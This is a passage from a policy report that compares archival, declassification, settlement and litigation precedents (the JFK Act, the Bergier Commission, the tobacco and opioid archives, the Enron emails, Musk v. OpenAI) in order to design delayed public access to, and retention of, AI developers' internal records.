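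More than half of the waiting cases exist because an agency missed a deadline. LLRX found in 2024 that the panel was still waiting for agencies to send the records in 400 of 1,336 appeals, some since 2011. New procedures from ISOO (2026) let the panel vote to return unanswered cases to the agency, which then gets another year for an initial decision or another 180 days for an internal appeal. This seems generous to an agency that has already missed its deadline. A delayed-access rule could follow the 2009 order's treatment of referrals, so that an owner who does not answer in time loses the right to object.

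The new procedures also make each ruling a precedent. Agencies must update their secrecy guides to match it, and ISOO will check that they do. If this works, one decision could open many similar documents. Under similar procedures for AI records, a ruling that a certain kind of test transcript is harmless after three years could settle thousands of later requests.

### The JFK Act

By 1992 Congress had concluded that neither general design was working for records of President Kennedy's assassination. In the findings that open the *President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection Act of 1992*, it said that the executive branch's use of FOIA had prevented timely disclosure and that the secrecy order then in force had abolished declassification schedules. Without the Act, Congress's own records on the assassination would have stayed closed until at least 2029.

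The records of President Kennedy's assassination that were still closed in 1992 were mostly in the files of agencies such as the CIA and FBI. Those files showed what the agencies had known and what they had told the Warren Commission, which investigated the assassination in 1963 and 1964. By 1992, 98% of the commission's own records were public, with about 3,000 pages left to release, according to the final report of the Assassination Records Review Board. The gap between the commission's records and the agencies' files resembles the one between an AI developer's published safety report and its internal messages.

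The Act works in stages:

1. Every government office searches its files and prepares a catalogue entry for each record that needs review. It may not destroy or alter anything.
2. The office sends whatever it can release to the National Archives, which opens it within 30 days.
3. For anything it wants to hold back, the office names the legal ground and sends the record to the review board.
4. The board orders release unless there is "clear and convincing evidence" for postponement, which means keeping all or part of the record closed for longer.
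5. The President can overrule the board on executive-branch records, but must give a written, unclassified reason within 30 days.

Disclosure is the default, and whoever wants secrecy must justify it with "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard well above the "more likely than not" of an ordinary US civil case. The law allows postponement on five grounds: serious harm to defence, intelligence or foreign relations; substantial risk to a living informant; a serious invasion of privacy; harm to a confidential relationship that still needs protection; and exposure of methods still used to protect officials. In nearly every case the harm must also outweigh the public interest in disclosure.

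Most of these grounds depend on present circumstances. An intelligence method qualifies for postponement if the government still uses it or reasonably expects to, and has not officially disclosed it. The same wording would suit the launch file's note on the software flaw. The Act also required the board to recommend a date or event after which each postponed item could be released. For the note, that event could be the repair of the flaw.

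The Act's five grounds for postponing release do not include trade secrets. The Act even forbids postponing records created outside government, except for names and identities that the five grounds protect. That rule was acceptable for letters and witness statements from the 1960s, but applying it to an AI company's training log would probably provoke immediate lawsuits. A legislature would therefore have to add a commercial ground and decide how long it lasts.

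### The review board and its reach

The board had five members, all private citizens with no earlier role in the official investigations. At least one had to be a historian and at least one a lawyer. The President had to consider candidates recommended by associations of historians, archivists and lawyers, and the Senate confirmed the nominees. The President could remove a member only for reasons such as neglect of duty, and the member could challenge the removal in court.

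Congress gave the board unusual powers. It could question officials, demand additional files to check whether an agency had missed something, and require a written account of any destroyed record. When it agreed to postpone a record's release, it had to look for a part, a substitute or a summary that the agency could release. It also published notices of its decisions, so researchers knew roughly what was missing. By comparison, the CIA can refuse to say whether a record exists. ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)* page lists two cases in 2026 in which the panel upheld such a refusal.

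The Act gave the board less power over privately held records. Its definition of an assassination record covers material that government bodies created or obtained. But the board could ask the Attorney General to subpoena private people for testimony and documents, and could seek the release of papers under court seal. The board also declared Abraham Zapruder's home film of the shooting to be an assassination record, after which the government took ownership of it. Arbitrators later awarded the family $16 million. An AI company would probably also ask for compensation, and for a much larger sum, if forced disclosure made its secrets worthless.

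The board voted on more than 27,000 redacted records before it closed in September 1998. Agencies agreed to open over 33,000 more without a vote. Once agencies learned how the board was likely to rule, they often agreed to release records before it voted. This is a good argument for a strong board, even if it can examine only some of the files.

### After the 25-year deadline

Congress required every record to open in full by 26 October 2017, 25 years after the Act became law. Only the President could extend the deadline, by certifying that an identifiable harm to defence, intelligence, law enforcement or foreign relations outweighed the public interest.

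President Trump released about 2,900 records on the day and gave agencies six more months to review the rest. In April 2018 he postponed the release of the remaining redacted material until October 2021. President Biden postponed it again, citing the pandemic's effect on the review, and released large batches in December 2021 and December 2022. By June 2023, when Biden made what the White House called a final certification, more than 99% of the records were available. Agencies' plans tied the release of the rest to future events, such as the death of a named person.

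The deadline did produce results, but six years late, after two presidents had treated it as negotiable. The review board, which might have helped to enforce the deadline, had closed 19 years before it. When agencies then took their objections to the President, no independent body with access to the files could test them. A delayed-access rule for AI records should keep its review board running at least until every record is open.

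In January 2025 Trump, back in office, ordered a plan for the full release of the Kennedy assassination files. On 17 March he announced that they would come out the next day, and the National Archives began publishing them on schedule. The newly unredacted pages exposed the Social Security numbers of several hundred people, including former congressional staff who were still alive. The government had held these papers for decades, but a long delay protects people only if somebody uses it to prepare the files. Officials instead removed the old redactions in a hurry, without separating expired intelligence secrets from personal data that was still sensitive.

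### Nazi war crimes and Epstein

The Nazi War Crimes Disclosure Act of 1998 had the same presumption of release as the JFK Act but no independent board. Agencies searched for records about Nazi war criminals and decided on exemptions themselves, while a working group of officials and three members of the public supervised them. By 2007 the agencies had opened about eight million pages. But for several years the CIA read the law narrowly and withheld material about former Nazis who had worked for it, relenting in 2005 after pressure from members of Congress. Supervision by a committee eventually worked, but it needed politicians willing to intervene, and most subjects do not attract that attention.

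The Epstein Files Transparency Act, which became law on 19 November 2025, gave the Justice Department 30 days to publish its unclassified records about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The department could withhold some material, including victims' identities, images of child sexual abuse and anything that would harm an active investigation. It could not withhold records because they were embarrassing, politically sensitive or damaging to someone's reputation, and it had to justify its redactions in writing.

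The department published only part of the material by the deadline and released more than three million further pages at the end of January 2026. Its haste led to redaction errors. Within days it took down thousands of documents because victims' lawyers had found names and other identifying details in them, and critics complained that it had hidden too much about other people.

Thirty days was too short for a collection of that size, but the JFK releases show that even 25 years does not guarantee adequate review. The volume of material per reviewer probably matters more than the length of the delay, and AI developers produce a great deal of material. For example, nobody could redact the agent transcripts from the Hugging Face incident by hand in a month. It would be more practical for companies to mark personal data and security details when they create the records, so that reviewers do not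 have to start from nothing years later.

### AI filings that governments already hold

AI developers send governments only a small share of their records. Existing law would keep most of that share closed for a long time.

At the US federal level, the main new source of records is a voluntary scheme that President Trump ordered in June 2026. Developers give the government access to their most capable models 30 days before releasing them to any other organisation (Federal News Network, *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*, 2026). Agencies also run a classified process for measuring the models' hacking abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to fall under the scheme (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026).

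The results of classified tests are exempt from FOIA, and a 1959 statute separately lets the NSA withhold information about its activities. A test result from 2026 would normally lose its classification on 31 December 2051 if archivists judge it worth keeping permanently. The NSA could argue for keeping it classified longer because it reveals something about code-breaking or a current vulnerability. Documents the company supplied would probably also fall under the business exemption, which lasts as long as they meet the legal test for confidentiality.

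Declassification would not necessarily put the papers in a public archive either. Federal law lets the National Archives take over records of continuing value once they are 30 years old. In 1978 Congress shortened that period from 50 years, according to the notes in the Justia edition of the US Code. Agencies can agree to transfer papers earlier, but a scholar might reasonably plan on waiting until the late 2050s.

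California's SB 53 exempts developers' risk summaries and incident reports from the state's Public Records Act, with no end date. From 2027 the state's emergency services office must publish an annual report on incidents, but only in anonymous and combined form. A researcher could learn how many incidents developers reported in a year, but not which companies had them.

In the UK, developers agree to give information to the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its papers are public records, so those from 2026 that archivists select for preservation should reach the National Archives by 2046. The exemption from disclosure for commercial interests lapses after 30 years at most. The exemption for information that a company gave in confidence has no fixed end and applies as long as the company could sue over the disclosure. Companies that share test results under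 a confidentiality agreement would presumably rely on it.

The European Union has the strongest power to demand documents. Its AI Act lets the European Commission require technical documentation from makers of general-purpose models and requires makers of the most capable ones to report serious incidents. The Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Anyone living in the EU can request Commission documents under a 2001 regulation, but the Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires release. That protection normally ends after 30 years, when the EU's historical archives open, which means 2056 for a filing from 2026. The Commission can extend the protection for commercial and privacy reasons.

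The dates can be compared for a risk summary that a developer files in 2026.

| Where the developer files it | Earliest general opening | What could keep it closed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agency | End of 2051, if classified | Business exemption, with no fixed end |
| California | No date | SB 53's exemption |
| UK | 2046 | Duty of confidence, with no fixed end |
| EU | 2056 | Extension for commercial interests |

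All of these periods come from laws about diplomacy, defence and ordinary administration. Even Britain's 20-year period is several times longer than the delay that would seem useful for judging a launch decision, and the protection for business information can last even longer.

### Records that stay with the company

The launch file would not fall under any of these laws while it remained on the developer's computers. FOIA covers records that an agency has created or obtained and that it controls. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that the raw data from a federally funded diabetes study by private researchers were not agency records, because the government had the right to ask for the data but had never done so.

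The British and European laws have similar limits. UK freedom of information law covers information held by a public authority or by someone else on its behalf, and the EU regulation covers documents in an institution's possession. Government contracts are a partial exception. Executive Order 13526 treats a contractor's records as federal records if the contract puts them under an agency's control, so a defence ministry that buys an AI system could include such a term in the contract. The term would cover records about that system, though probably not the minutes of meetings about a commercial launch.

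The rule about possession also gives companies a reason to limit what they hand over. A developer can let officials test a model or read a document on a screen without leaving a copy. The June 2026 scheme mostly gives the government access to models, so the government's files may contain its own test results but none of the developer's training logs or staff messages. If legislators made filings easier to obtain and changed nothing else, developers in voluntary schemes would probably file less.

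A legislature could solve this by requiring developers to deposit their records with an archive, or by creating a right to inspect them where they are. Either would need a new law like the JFK Act, with its own list of records and grounds for postponing their release. That law would also have to override conflicting secrecy rules. The JFK Act explicitly overrode all such rules except those protecting tax returns and the terms on which donors had given papers to the government.

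The table compares the existing models.

| Law | Trigger | Delay | Who decides | Standard for secrecy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US FOIA | A request | None set; often months or years | Agency, then a court | Agency must justify an exemption | Useful for known records; business exemption has no end date |
| US Executive Order 13526 | Age of the record | 25 years; some records 50, 75 or more | Agency, then ISCAP, then the President | Harm that is "clearly and demonstrably" to be expected | Releases by default, but with missed deadlines and a backlog of appeals |
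| UK Public Records Act | Age of the record | 20 years | Department and minister, with an advisory council | Approved reason to retain the file, or an exemption | Regular releases; some files stayed hidden for decades |
| JFK Act | A law on one subject | Immediate, with full release after 25 years | Independent board, then the President | Clear and convincing evidence | More than 99% open by 2023; final releases late and careless with personal data |
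| Nazi War Crimes Disclosure Act | A law on one subject | None set | Agencies, with a supervising group | Specific harm, against a presumption of release | About eight million pages; CIA resisted until 2005 |
| Epstein Files Transparency Act | A law on one subject | 30 days | Justice Department | Listed exceptions; embarrassment excluded | Millions of pages, late, with victims' details exposed |

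## Choosing a legal model: cases where private companies' files were opened

The laws in the previous section mostly open government papers, so they would not cover the launch file. Outsiders have gained access to company files in other ways. Switzerland's parliament ordered companies to open their archives to historians, US tobacco and opioid companies agreed to publish their papers when they settled lawsuits, a US regulator published emails it had collected in an investigation, and Elon Musk and OpenAI filed private messages as evidence against each other. The Swiss case is probably the most useful for designing a delayed-access rule, because the historians had a legal right to read the archives without suing first.

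### Switzerland's Bergier Commission

In 1996 Switzerland faced an international crisis over gold that its central bank had bought from Nazi Germany and money that victims of the Nazis had left in Swiss banks. On 13 December both houses of parliament unanimously adopted a decree providing for an independent investigation. The government appointed nine experts, most of them historians, as the Independent Commission of Experts Switzerland – Second World War. It is usually called the Bergier Commission, after its chairman, Jean-François Bergier.

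Until then, Swiss companies had rarely let historians into their archives. Under the decree, they had to give the commission "access to all records" relevant to its work, according to its final report, *Switzerland, National Socialism and the Second World War* (2002). This duty overrode every legal or contractual duty of secrecy, including banking secrecy. The parliamentary draft also explicitly put the investigation above lawyers' duty of secrecy, according to *1048 comptes dormants des victimes nazies dans les banques suisses*, from Année politique suisse. By contrast, METR's access to Anthropic excludes legally privileged papers.

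The decree also banned companies from destroying relevant files, sending them abroad or making them harder to reach. It provided for prison sentences of up to three years, according to the translator's notes to the *Decree on the Legal Investigation of the Assets Deposited in Switzerland* (1997).

In return, the researchers accepted a duty of official secrecy. They could read everything, but the public would see only their findings. The government had to publish these in full, except that it could omit names to protect living people. Companies received the studies about themselves before publication and sometimes sent long comments, but the commission decided which to accept. These terms are better than those of any outside assessor of an AI company.

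Parliament first gave the commission 5 million francs and raised this to 22 million in 1997. More than 40 researchers worked on the project at its busiest, most of them part-time. In five years they produced 17 studies, six shorter contributions and two volumes of legal opinions. Eichenberger, writing for the Swiss news service Swissinfo, puts the total at 25 volumes and 11,000 pages, plus a 600-page final report.

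Even this budget covered only part of the subject. According to an internal estimate in 1996, evaluating the relevant papers in the Swiss Federal Archives alone would take 45 person-years. A parallel audit of dormant bank accounts, led by the former US central banker Paul Volcker, used about 650 auditors and cost about $300 million, according to JTA's *Swiss Banks May Have Destroyed Documents*. If a legislature gave scholars a right to read AI developers' records but little money, they would produce very little history from them.

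### What the historians found in the archives

The right to read files was of limited use when nobody knew where they were. Some companies had professional archivists, but at others the researchers had to dust and tidy the archive before they could start. One large bank had forgotten that it still held the papers of a smaller bank it had sold in 1989, and had lost the key to the cellar where they were stored.

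The commission had a more serious dispute with UBS. The bank gave the commission an inventory of its holdings in 1997, but in early 2001, when the research was almost finished, the historians found by chance a newer database that made the bank's papers much easier to search. UBS considered the database an internal management tool that it did not have to share, but the commission saw it as part of the archive and called the bank's conduct improper.

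A law for AI records should settle this point in its definitions. A large developer's logs and transcripts may contain billions of words, and a scholar without the company's search tools would have to rely on its staff to find things. The outsiders who studied the Hugging Face incident had this problem with OpenAI.

Some of the Swiss records no longer existed. In 1994 the Union Bank of Switzerland (later part of UBS) destroyed around 90% of the papers of Interhandel, a holding company with disputed German connections. Swiss law required companies to keep routine business records for only ten years. In January 1997, a month after the decree banned destruction, Christoph Meili, a night watchman at the same bank, rescued documents that were due to be shredded. The authorities investigated the bank for breaking the decree, and the bank started proceedings against Meili for breaking bank secrecy,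 but both cases ended without result.

Marc Perrenoud, the commission's scientific adviser, later said that the historians had suspected some companies of withholding material but had no proof. Swissinfo reports that they could have sent in the police but feared that companies would respond by destroying archives. A right of access therefore needs some way to find out which records exist before anyone asks for them.

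Historians could often fill the gaps from other archives, because the Allies had watched suspect Swiss companies during the war and seized German records after it. Scholars of AI would have fewer outside sources. A cloud provider might have logs of a training run, and an outside evaluator might have notes, but probably only the developer would have the minutes of a launch meeting.

Companies that had preserved their papers complained that they would receive more attention than companies that had thrown theirs away. The commission replied that it used other archives to investigate the companies without papers, and it publicly thanked those that had kept them. This seems a rather weak incentive to preserve records. If an AI law only opened whatever records a developer had, the developer that kept its records most carefully would be the most exposed.

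### What happened to the copies

The commission wanted to preserve its whole research archive so that other historians could check its work. But in July 2001 the Swiss government allowed companies to take back the photocopies that researchers had made in the companies' archives. The decision affected about 12,000 records.

Swissinfo's *Bergier commission regrets decision to return documents* reports that the commission had collected more than 100,000 documents and had asked the government to archive them. One member, Jakob Tanner, said that keeping them in one place would have made it far easier to scrutinise the commission's work. Another, Georg Kreis, doubted that companies would open their archives to historians again. The right of access ended when the decree expired at the end of 2001.

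The commission acknowledged that exclusive access conflicts with the basic research rule that other people must be able to check the results. METR's review of Anthropic has the same weakness. Switzerland handled another set of bank papers better. According to Swissinfo's *Dormant asset files transferred to Swiss archives*, copies of documents used by a tribunal for victims' claims went to the Federal Archives, closed to the general public for 30 years. An AI law could require the copies that its first researchers make to be archived in the same way, preferably with a much shorter closure.

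### The tobacco settlements

The US tobacco archive started with a leak in May 1994, when Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), received a box of around 4,000 pages of secret industry documents, he recalls in *Tobacco documents* (2021). Minnesota sued the major tobacco companies that year, and its lawyers sought as many internal papers as possible. The companies eventually produced more than 33 million pages, according to *Filtered or Unfiltered Information* (1999), an article in the William Mitchell Law Review. The judge had ordered two depositories for them, one in Minneapolis and one in Guildford, England.

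The hardest fight was over attorney-client privilege, which lets clients keep confidential communications with their lawyers out of court. US law makes an exception for communications that further a crime or fraud. Minnesota argued that the companies had used lawyers to hide evidence, which the companies denied. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents* reports that in May 1997 the judge found Minnesota had met the first threshold for using the exception, without concluding that anyone had committed fraud.

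The companies claimed privilege for too many documents to rule on individually, so a court-appointed official, Mark Gehan, reviewed samples from some 240,000. The Associated Press reported that he rejected the claim for thousands of documents and recommended keeping many other groups of documents closed. On 7 March 1998, the judge ordered the release of 39,000 documents, citing evidence of crime or fraud and a "pattern of abuse" of privilege. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco's Files Opened for Trial Use* that a US Supreme Court decision the following month cleared the way for their use at the trial.

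An AI developer could try the same tactic by inviting a lawyer to every launch meeting and marking the minutes as legal advice. A review board could copy Gehan's method and rule on groups of similar documents after reading a sample. The crime-fraud exception would help much less, because most launch decisions, including some bad ones, involve no fraud. A legislature would have to decide in advance how far privilege applies to old records. Switzerland decided that it did not apply at all, an approach American lawyers would surely resist.

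Minnesota's May 1998 settlement required the tobacco companies to keep the two depositories open to the public for ten years, as UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Litigation Documents* explains. That November, 46 other states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, which also required the companies to put documents online. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had broken racketeering law and ordered them to keep publishing documents from smoking and health lawsuits until September 2021.

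The Minneapolis depository closed when that order expired. It held 28,455 boxes and 93 million pages at the time, according to *One Final Look Inside the Archive That Exposed Big Tobacco*, republished by SEATCA, a tobacco-control alliance. Tasker writes in *Tobacco Document Depository Closes, but Access Remains Open at UCSF* that the companies' own document websites were also due to come down. Scholars still have the documents because a university had been copying them for about 20 years.

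### The San Francisco archive

UCSF opened its tobacco archive in 2002 with 40 million pages from the settlement. It received $7.5 million from a foundation created by the settlement and put $5 million of this into an endowment. The tobacco collection holds 14 million documents according to UCSF Industry Documents Library (2002), though the figure may be out of date. The whole library, which also includes papers from the opioid, food, chemical and other industries, held about 24.2 million documents and 136.5 million pages in May 2025, according to Glantz (2025), in *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here*.

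By 2021 more than 1,000 papers and reports had cited the tobacco documents. In 2000 an expert committee used the documents to show that the companies had worked for years to undermine the World Health Organization's tobacco programme. Glantz also credits the documents with helping to bring about tobacco laws, from local ordinances to the international treaty on tobacco control. Those laws had other causes too, and Glantz, who has spent much of a career on this archive, is hardly a neutral judge of it. Still, the volume of research is impressive given that most of the documents came from a few companies.

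The archive holds what lawyers asked for, so it covers smoking and health much better than anything else the companies did. It also contains documents that mention people who had nothing to do with the lawsuits. UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that some people find their own names in it, and that the companies' files included letters from consumers. An AI company's equivalent would be a user's stored conversation about chest pain, which is far more private than most letters to a cigarette maker.

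In 2021 the library drew on its experience to advise on later settlements in *Technical Recommendations for Preserving Industry Documents Disclosed in Litigation*. It recommends that companies publish a log of every redaction with the reason for it, and that members of the public be able to challenge redactions before an independent reviewer. A company could withhold a trade secret for three years after creating the document, then ask the reviewer for further three-year periods. Nothing else in these cases comes as close to a delay period for company secrets. The library also wants companies to hand over Slack messages in their original export format, with the sender and time of each.

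The library estimates a total cost of $3 million for 10 million pages, including an endowment to keep them online permanently, if the company supplies clean, indexed and redacted files. If the archive has to do that work, the total rises to $5.3 million. Screening and redaction alone cost between $0.35 and $0.75 a page.

AI transcripts could be expensive to screen. Outsiders reviewed about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. If these averaged a million words each, they would fill 2.6 million pages of 500 words, and screening them would cost roughly $0.9 million to $2 million at the 2021 prices. AI tools have presumably made screening cheaper since then, but someone would still have to check their work.

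### The opioid archive

UCSF and Johns Hopkins University started a similar archive in 2021 for companies involved in the US opioid epidemic. Its early contents show how much a settlement archive depends on which companies settle. In May 2022 it held 1,526,747 documents (Glantz, 2022, *Here's an approachable introduction to the growing collection of industry insider documents*), and about 1.4 million of them came from one bankrupt manufacturer, Mallinckrodt (Kurtzman, 2022, *Opioid Industry Archive Releases 1.4M Documents from Leading Opioid Maker*).

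In February 2021, the consulting firm McKinsey, which had advised opioid makers on sales, agreed to pay about $574 million to 47 states and other US jurisdictions and to open its files on this work. The terms are in the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assented-to Motion for Entry of Judgment* (2021). McKinsey denied any wrongdoing, and no court found any. The settlement still produced more than 114,000 documents from 2004 to 2019, according to a university announcement in India Education Diary.

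The judgment's secrecy rules are a good model for AI. McKinsey could redact trade secrets, but the definition excluded opioid sales strategies and internal messages about them, which were the main subject of the case. A law for AI records could likewise exclude launch decisions and safety warnings from its definition of trade secrets, even when a training method discussed in the same document qualifies as one. McKinsey also had to give unredacted copies to any participating state that asked, so someone outside the company could see what it had redacted.

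Anyone, including a journalist, can challenge a redaction. A state first decides whether the challenge has enough merit to go ahead. If the challenge goes ahead and the two sides cannot agree, a third party appointed jointly by the state and McKinsey decides, and the loser can appeal to a court. Seven years after handing over its documents, McKinsey must review every remaining trade-secret redaction if a state asks. Requiring a state to ask is a weakness, since the officials who negotiated the deal may have moved on by then.

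The archive has yet to receive its largest collection. In 2021, Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, promised as part of a bankruptcy plan to publish tens of millions of documents, including hundreds of thousands of privileged ones. Purdue Pharma (2021) said the repository would initially hold about 13.7 million. The US Supreme Court rejected the plan in 2024 because it shielded the company's owners, the Sackler family, from lawsuits.

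A new settlement took effect in May 2026. It covers more than 30 million documents (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid*), more than the entire UCSF library held a year earlier. Purdue Pharma (2025) confirmed that they again include privileged papers. A 14-member board will oversee the repository (Cole Schotz, *Members Of Purdue Public Record Disclosure Board Named*). A dispute unrelated to the documents therefore delayed historians by about five years.

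### The Enron emails

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission was investigating whether Enron and others had manipulated energy markets in the western states, and collected a large quantity of employees' email. In March 2003 it published the emails online, on the grounds that the public should see the evidence.

Before the Enron emails were released in 2003, researchers had almost never had access to a large company's real email. The version most of them use, distributed by Carnegie Mellon University, has about half a million messages from some 150 people, mostly senior managers. Computer scientists have used it to develop email-sorting software, study who talks to whom in an organisation, and test search tools for lawyers. Most of this work had little to do with energy markets, and nobody could have predicted much of it at the time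 of the release.

The release let strangers read employees' messages about family, health and money, though most of these employees faced no accusation. The regulator removed some messages after complaints, and the university later deleted more at employees' request. In 2013 the software company Nuix still found more than 10,000 items with private information in a widely used copy, including credit card numbers, Social Security numbers and medical details.

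Deleting messages from one copy doesn't remove them from the others. A version of the Enron emails went into the Pile, a public collection of text that AI developers have used to train language models. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois showed that a model trained on the Pile could reproduce some of the email addresses in it. Keeping the Enron emails in a secure reading room would have prevented most of this harm, but also much of the research. Staff messages from an AI company would be about as revealing as Enron's.

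An AI regulator would find it hard to repeat the Enron release. The US Federal Trade Commission can demand internal records from companies, but federal law forbids it from publishing their trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

### OpenAI's records in *Musk v. OpenAI*

A lawsuit has already opened some of OpenAI's internal records. Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and now runs a competitor, sued OpenAI and its leaders in 2024, accusing them of abandoning its nonprofit mission.

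In March 2024 OpenAI itself published some of the correspondence, including a January 2016 email in which its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the organisation should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. Musk replied "Yup". Court filings in November 2024 added emails from 2015 to 2018 in which founders Musk, Sutskever, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued over who would control the organisation and whether it should become a business.

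A deposition (sworn questioning before trial) that became public in late 2025 covered OpenAI's 2023 leadership crisis. In it, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had sent to the independent directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. He had sent it as a disappearing email because he feared leaks. In January 2026 the court unsealed extracts from Brockman's private 2017 journal, including doubts about turning the nonprofit into a company without Musk.

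OpenAI would not have included the emails and journal entries from Musk's lawsuit in any public report, and historians of the company will use them for decades. But they are a poor substitute for an archive, because each side selected them to win the case. Musk's lawyers asked for documents about promises and money, so the emails include much about corporate control and little about safety testing. When the lawyers quoted Brockman's journal, OpenAI complained that they had left out the context, and it published longer passages. Readers could compare the two selections but could not read the whole journal.

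Court procedure narrows the selection further. The public can usually see only what the parties file, and a judge can seal trade secrets and other sensitive material, which would probably include a company's most dangerous test results. The company's most ordinary records would never be filed, though scholars need them to tell whether a dispute over one launch was unusual.

### Comparing the four routes

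| Route | Who can start it | What it reaches | Does it require proven wrongdoing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special statute (Bergier) | A legislature | Any company and record that the law covers | No |
| Settlement (tobacco, opioids) | A government or other claimant, with the company's agreement | Mostly papers already produced in the case, plus whatever the two sides negotiate | No, though the claim must be strong enough to make the company settle |
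| Regulator's release (Enron) | An agency with powers to collect and publish records | What the agency collected for its investigation | No, but there must be an investigation |
| Litigation (*Musk v. OpenAI*) | Anyone with a legal claim | What the parties file or use in court, unless a judge seals it | No, but privileged papers may require evidence of crime or fraud |

None of the four models requires proof of wrongdoing first, but only a statute can work without an accusation against a particular company. This matters for AI because near misses seldom lead to lawsuits. A statute can also set the same delay for every developer, whereas in the other cases the timing depended on when somebody sued or investigated.

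A statute would be hard to pass. Swiss historians had asked for access to company archives for years, and parliament acted only under heavy foreign pressure, half a century after the Second World War. A US legislature would also face demands for compensation for lost secrets. In its rules for online platforms, the EU has at least accepted that outside researchers can have a legal right to company data.

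A settlement could come sooner. If OpenAI settles California's suit over the Hugging Face incident and similar incidents, the state could ask for terms like McKinsey's, with a public redaction log, a right to challenge redactions and a date for reviewing trade secrets. That would open one company's files on a few incidents. The state should also require that an archive keep the copies, given the Swiss experience.

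## Deciding which records must be kept, and proving they are intact

Under any legal model, scholars can read only the records that still exist. In the launch-file example, no US law on AI would stop the developer from deleting the minutes and staff messages a week after the March release. The developer would have to keep them only if it expected a lawsuit in which they might be evidence.

### What AI laws already require

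California's SB 53 contains one retention duty. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details from documents the law requires it to publish, such as the report that accompanies a new model, but it must keep the redacted information for five years. The text in the AI law database AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) does not specify when the five years begin.

This duty covers only what a developer wrote into a document and then removed from the public version. If the developer blacked out the name of the server software in the March safety report's description of the hacking exercise, it would have to keep that name. But the argument over two more weeks of testing was never in the report, so SB 53 does not require anyone to keep the minutes. This gives a developer with something awkward to hide a reason to leave it out of the report rather than redact it.

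The duty to keep redacted information is also hard to enforce, because the law's penalty clause does not list failure to keep it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff, quotes the clause, which provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework.

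New York has copied both the duty and the gap. The final text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same five-year period and a similar list of penalties. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier version that also required a yearly independent audit, with a summary report that the developer had to keep for the life of the model plus five years. The legislature removed the audit when it amended the law in 2026.

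The European Union's AI Act requires more. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there who keeps the model's technical documentation available to regulators for ten years after release. This documentation covers the model's design, training, data and computing power and, for the most capable models, safety test results. Kodama and Chen explain that developers that sign the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, must also keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years.

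Signatories to the code are also expected to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, which is the closest any current rule comes to covering the launch minutes. But a note that the product chief approved the release would probably be enough, even though it would not show that the head of testing objected.

### The bills in Congress

Two American proposals would add federal duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) in June. The draft would require developers to keep redacted information for at least five years after publication. But the section containing this requirement would expire after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), so a company might be free to delete the information before the five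 years are up.

The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills and put the safety rules in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). They introduced it on 23 July, and the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach a floor vote in December. If the bill does not become law before the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

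The FRONTIER Act has three retention duties:

- A developer must keep redacted information for at least five years and send an unredacted copy of the publication to an official in the Commerce Department.
- A large developer must keep the full report of its yearly compliance audit for as long as it has a frontier model in use, plus five years. A company that always has a model on the market would have to keep every audit.
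- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a licensed outside body to assess its handling of catastrophic risk. Both must keep each assessment, and the materials supporting it, for at least five years.

The duty to keep supporting materials could preserve much of the launch file. If the assessors relied on the minutes, two organisations would have to keep a copy. But the bill lists no fine for developers who break this duty, although assessors who break it could lose their licences. The bill also exempts the assessments from the Freedom of Information Act with no end date.

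None of these laws and bills requires a developer to keep staff messages as such, or the records of an abandoned training run. An abandoned run leads to no release, so there is no safety report to redact. Yet the developer may have stopped the run because the model behaved badly, and a safety researcher would want to know that.

Lawmakers have written broader duties before. US securities rules require brokers to keep staff messages about the firm's business for at least three years. SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to keep enough detail about their safety tests for outsiders to repeat the tests.

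### A retention schedule for the launch file

Charnock and colleagues sort the facts that developers should disclose about internally used models into four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. These categories are a good basis for deciding which records to keep, because every disclosed fact should have a record that supports it. For example, Charnock and colleagues ask what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. If a company answers 80%, a researcher checking that figure in 2031 will need the log of changes and reviews.

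The schedule below applies these categories to the launch file and adds some related records. The periods are suggestions.

| Category | What to keep, and in what form | How long | What a later reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Hacking test: every transcript as raw text, with scores in a data file | 10 years | Exact model version, instructions, tools, scoring rules and the risk threshold then in force |
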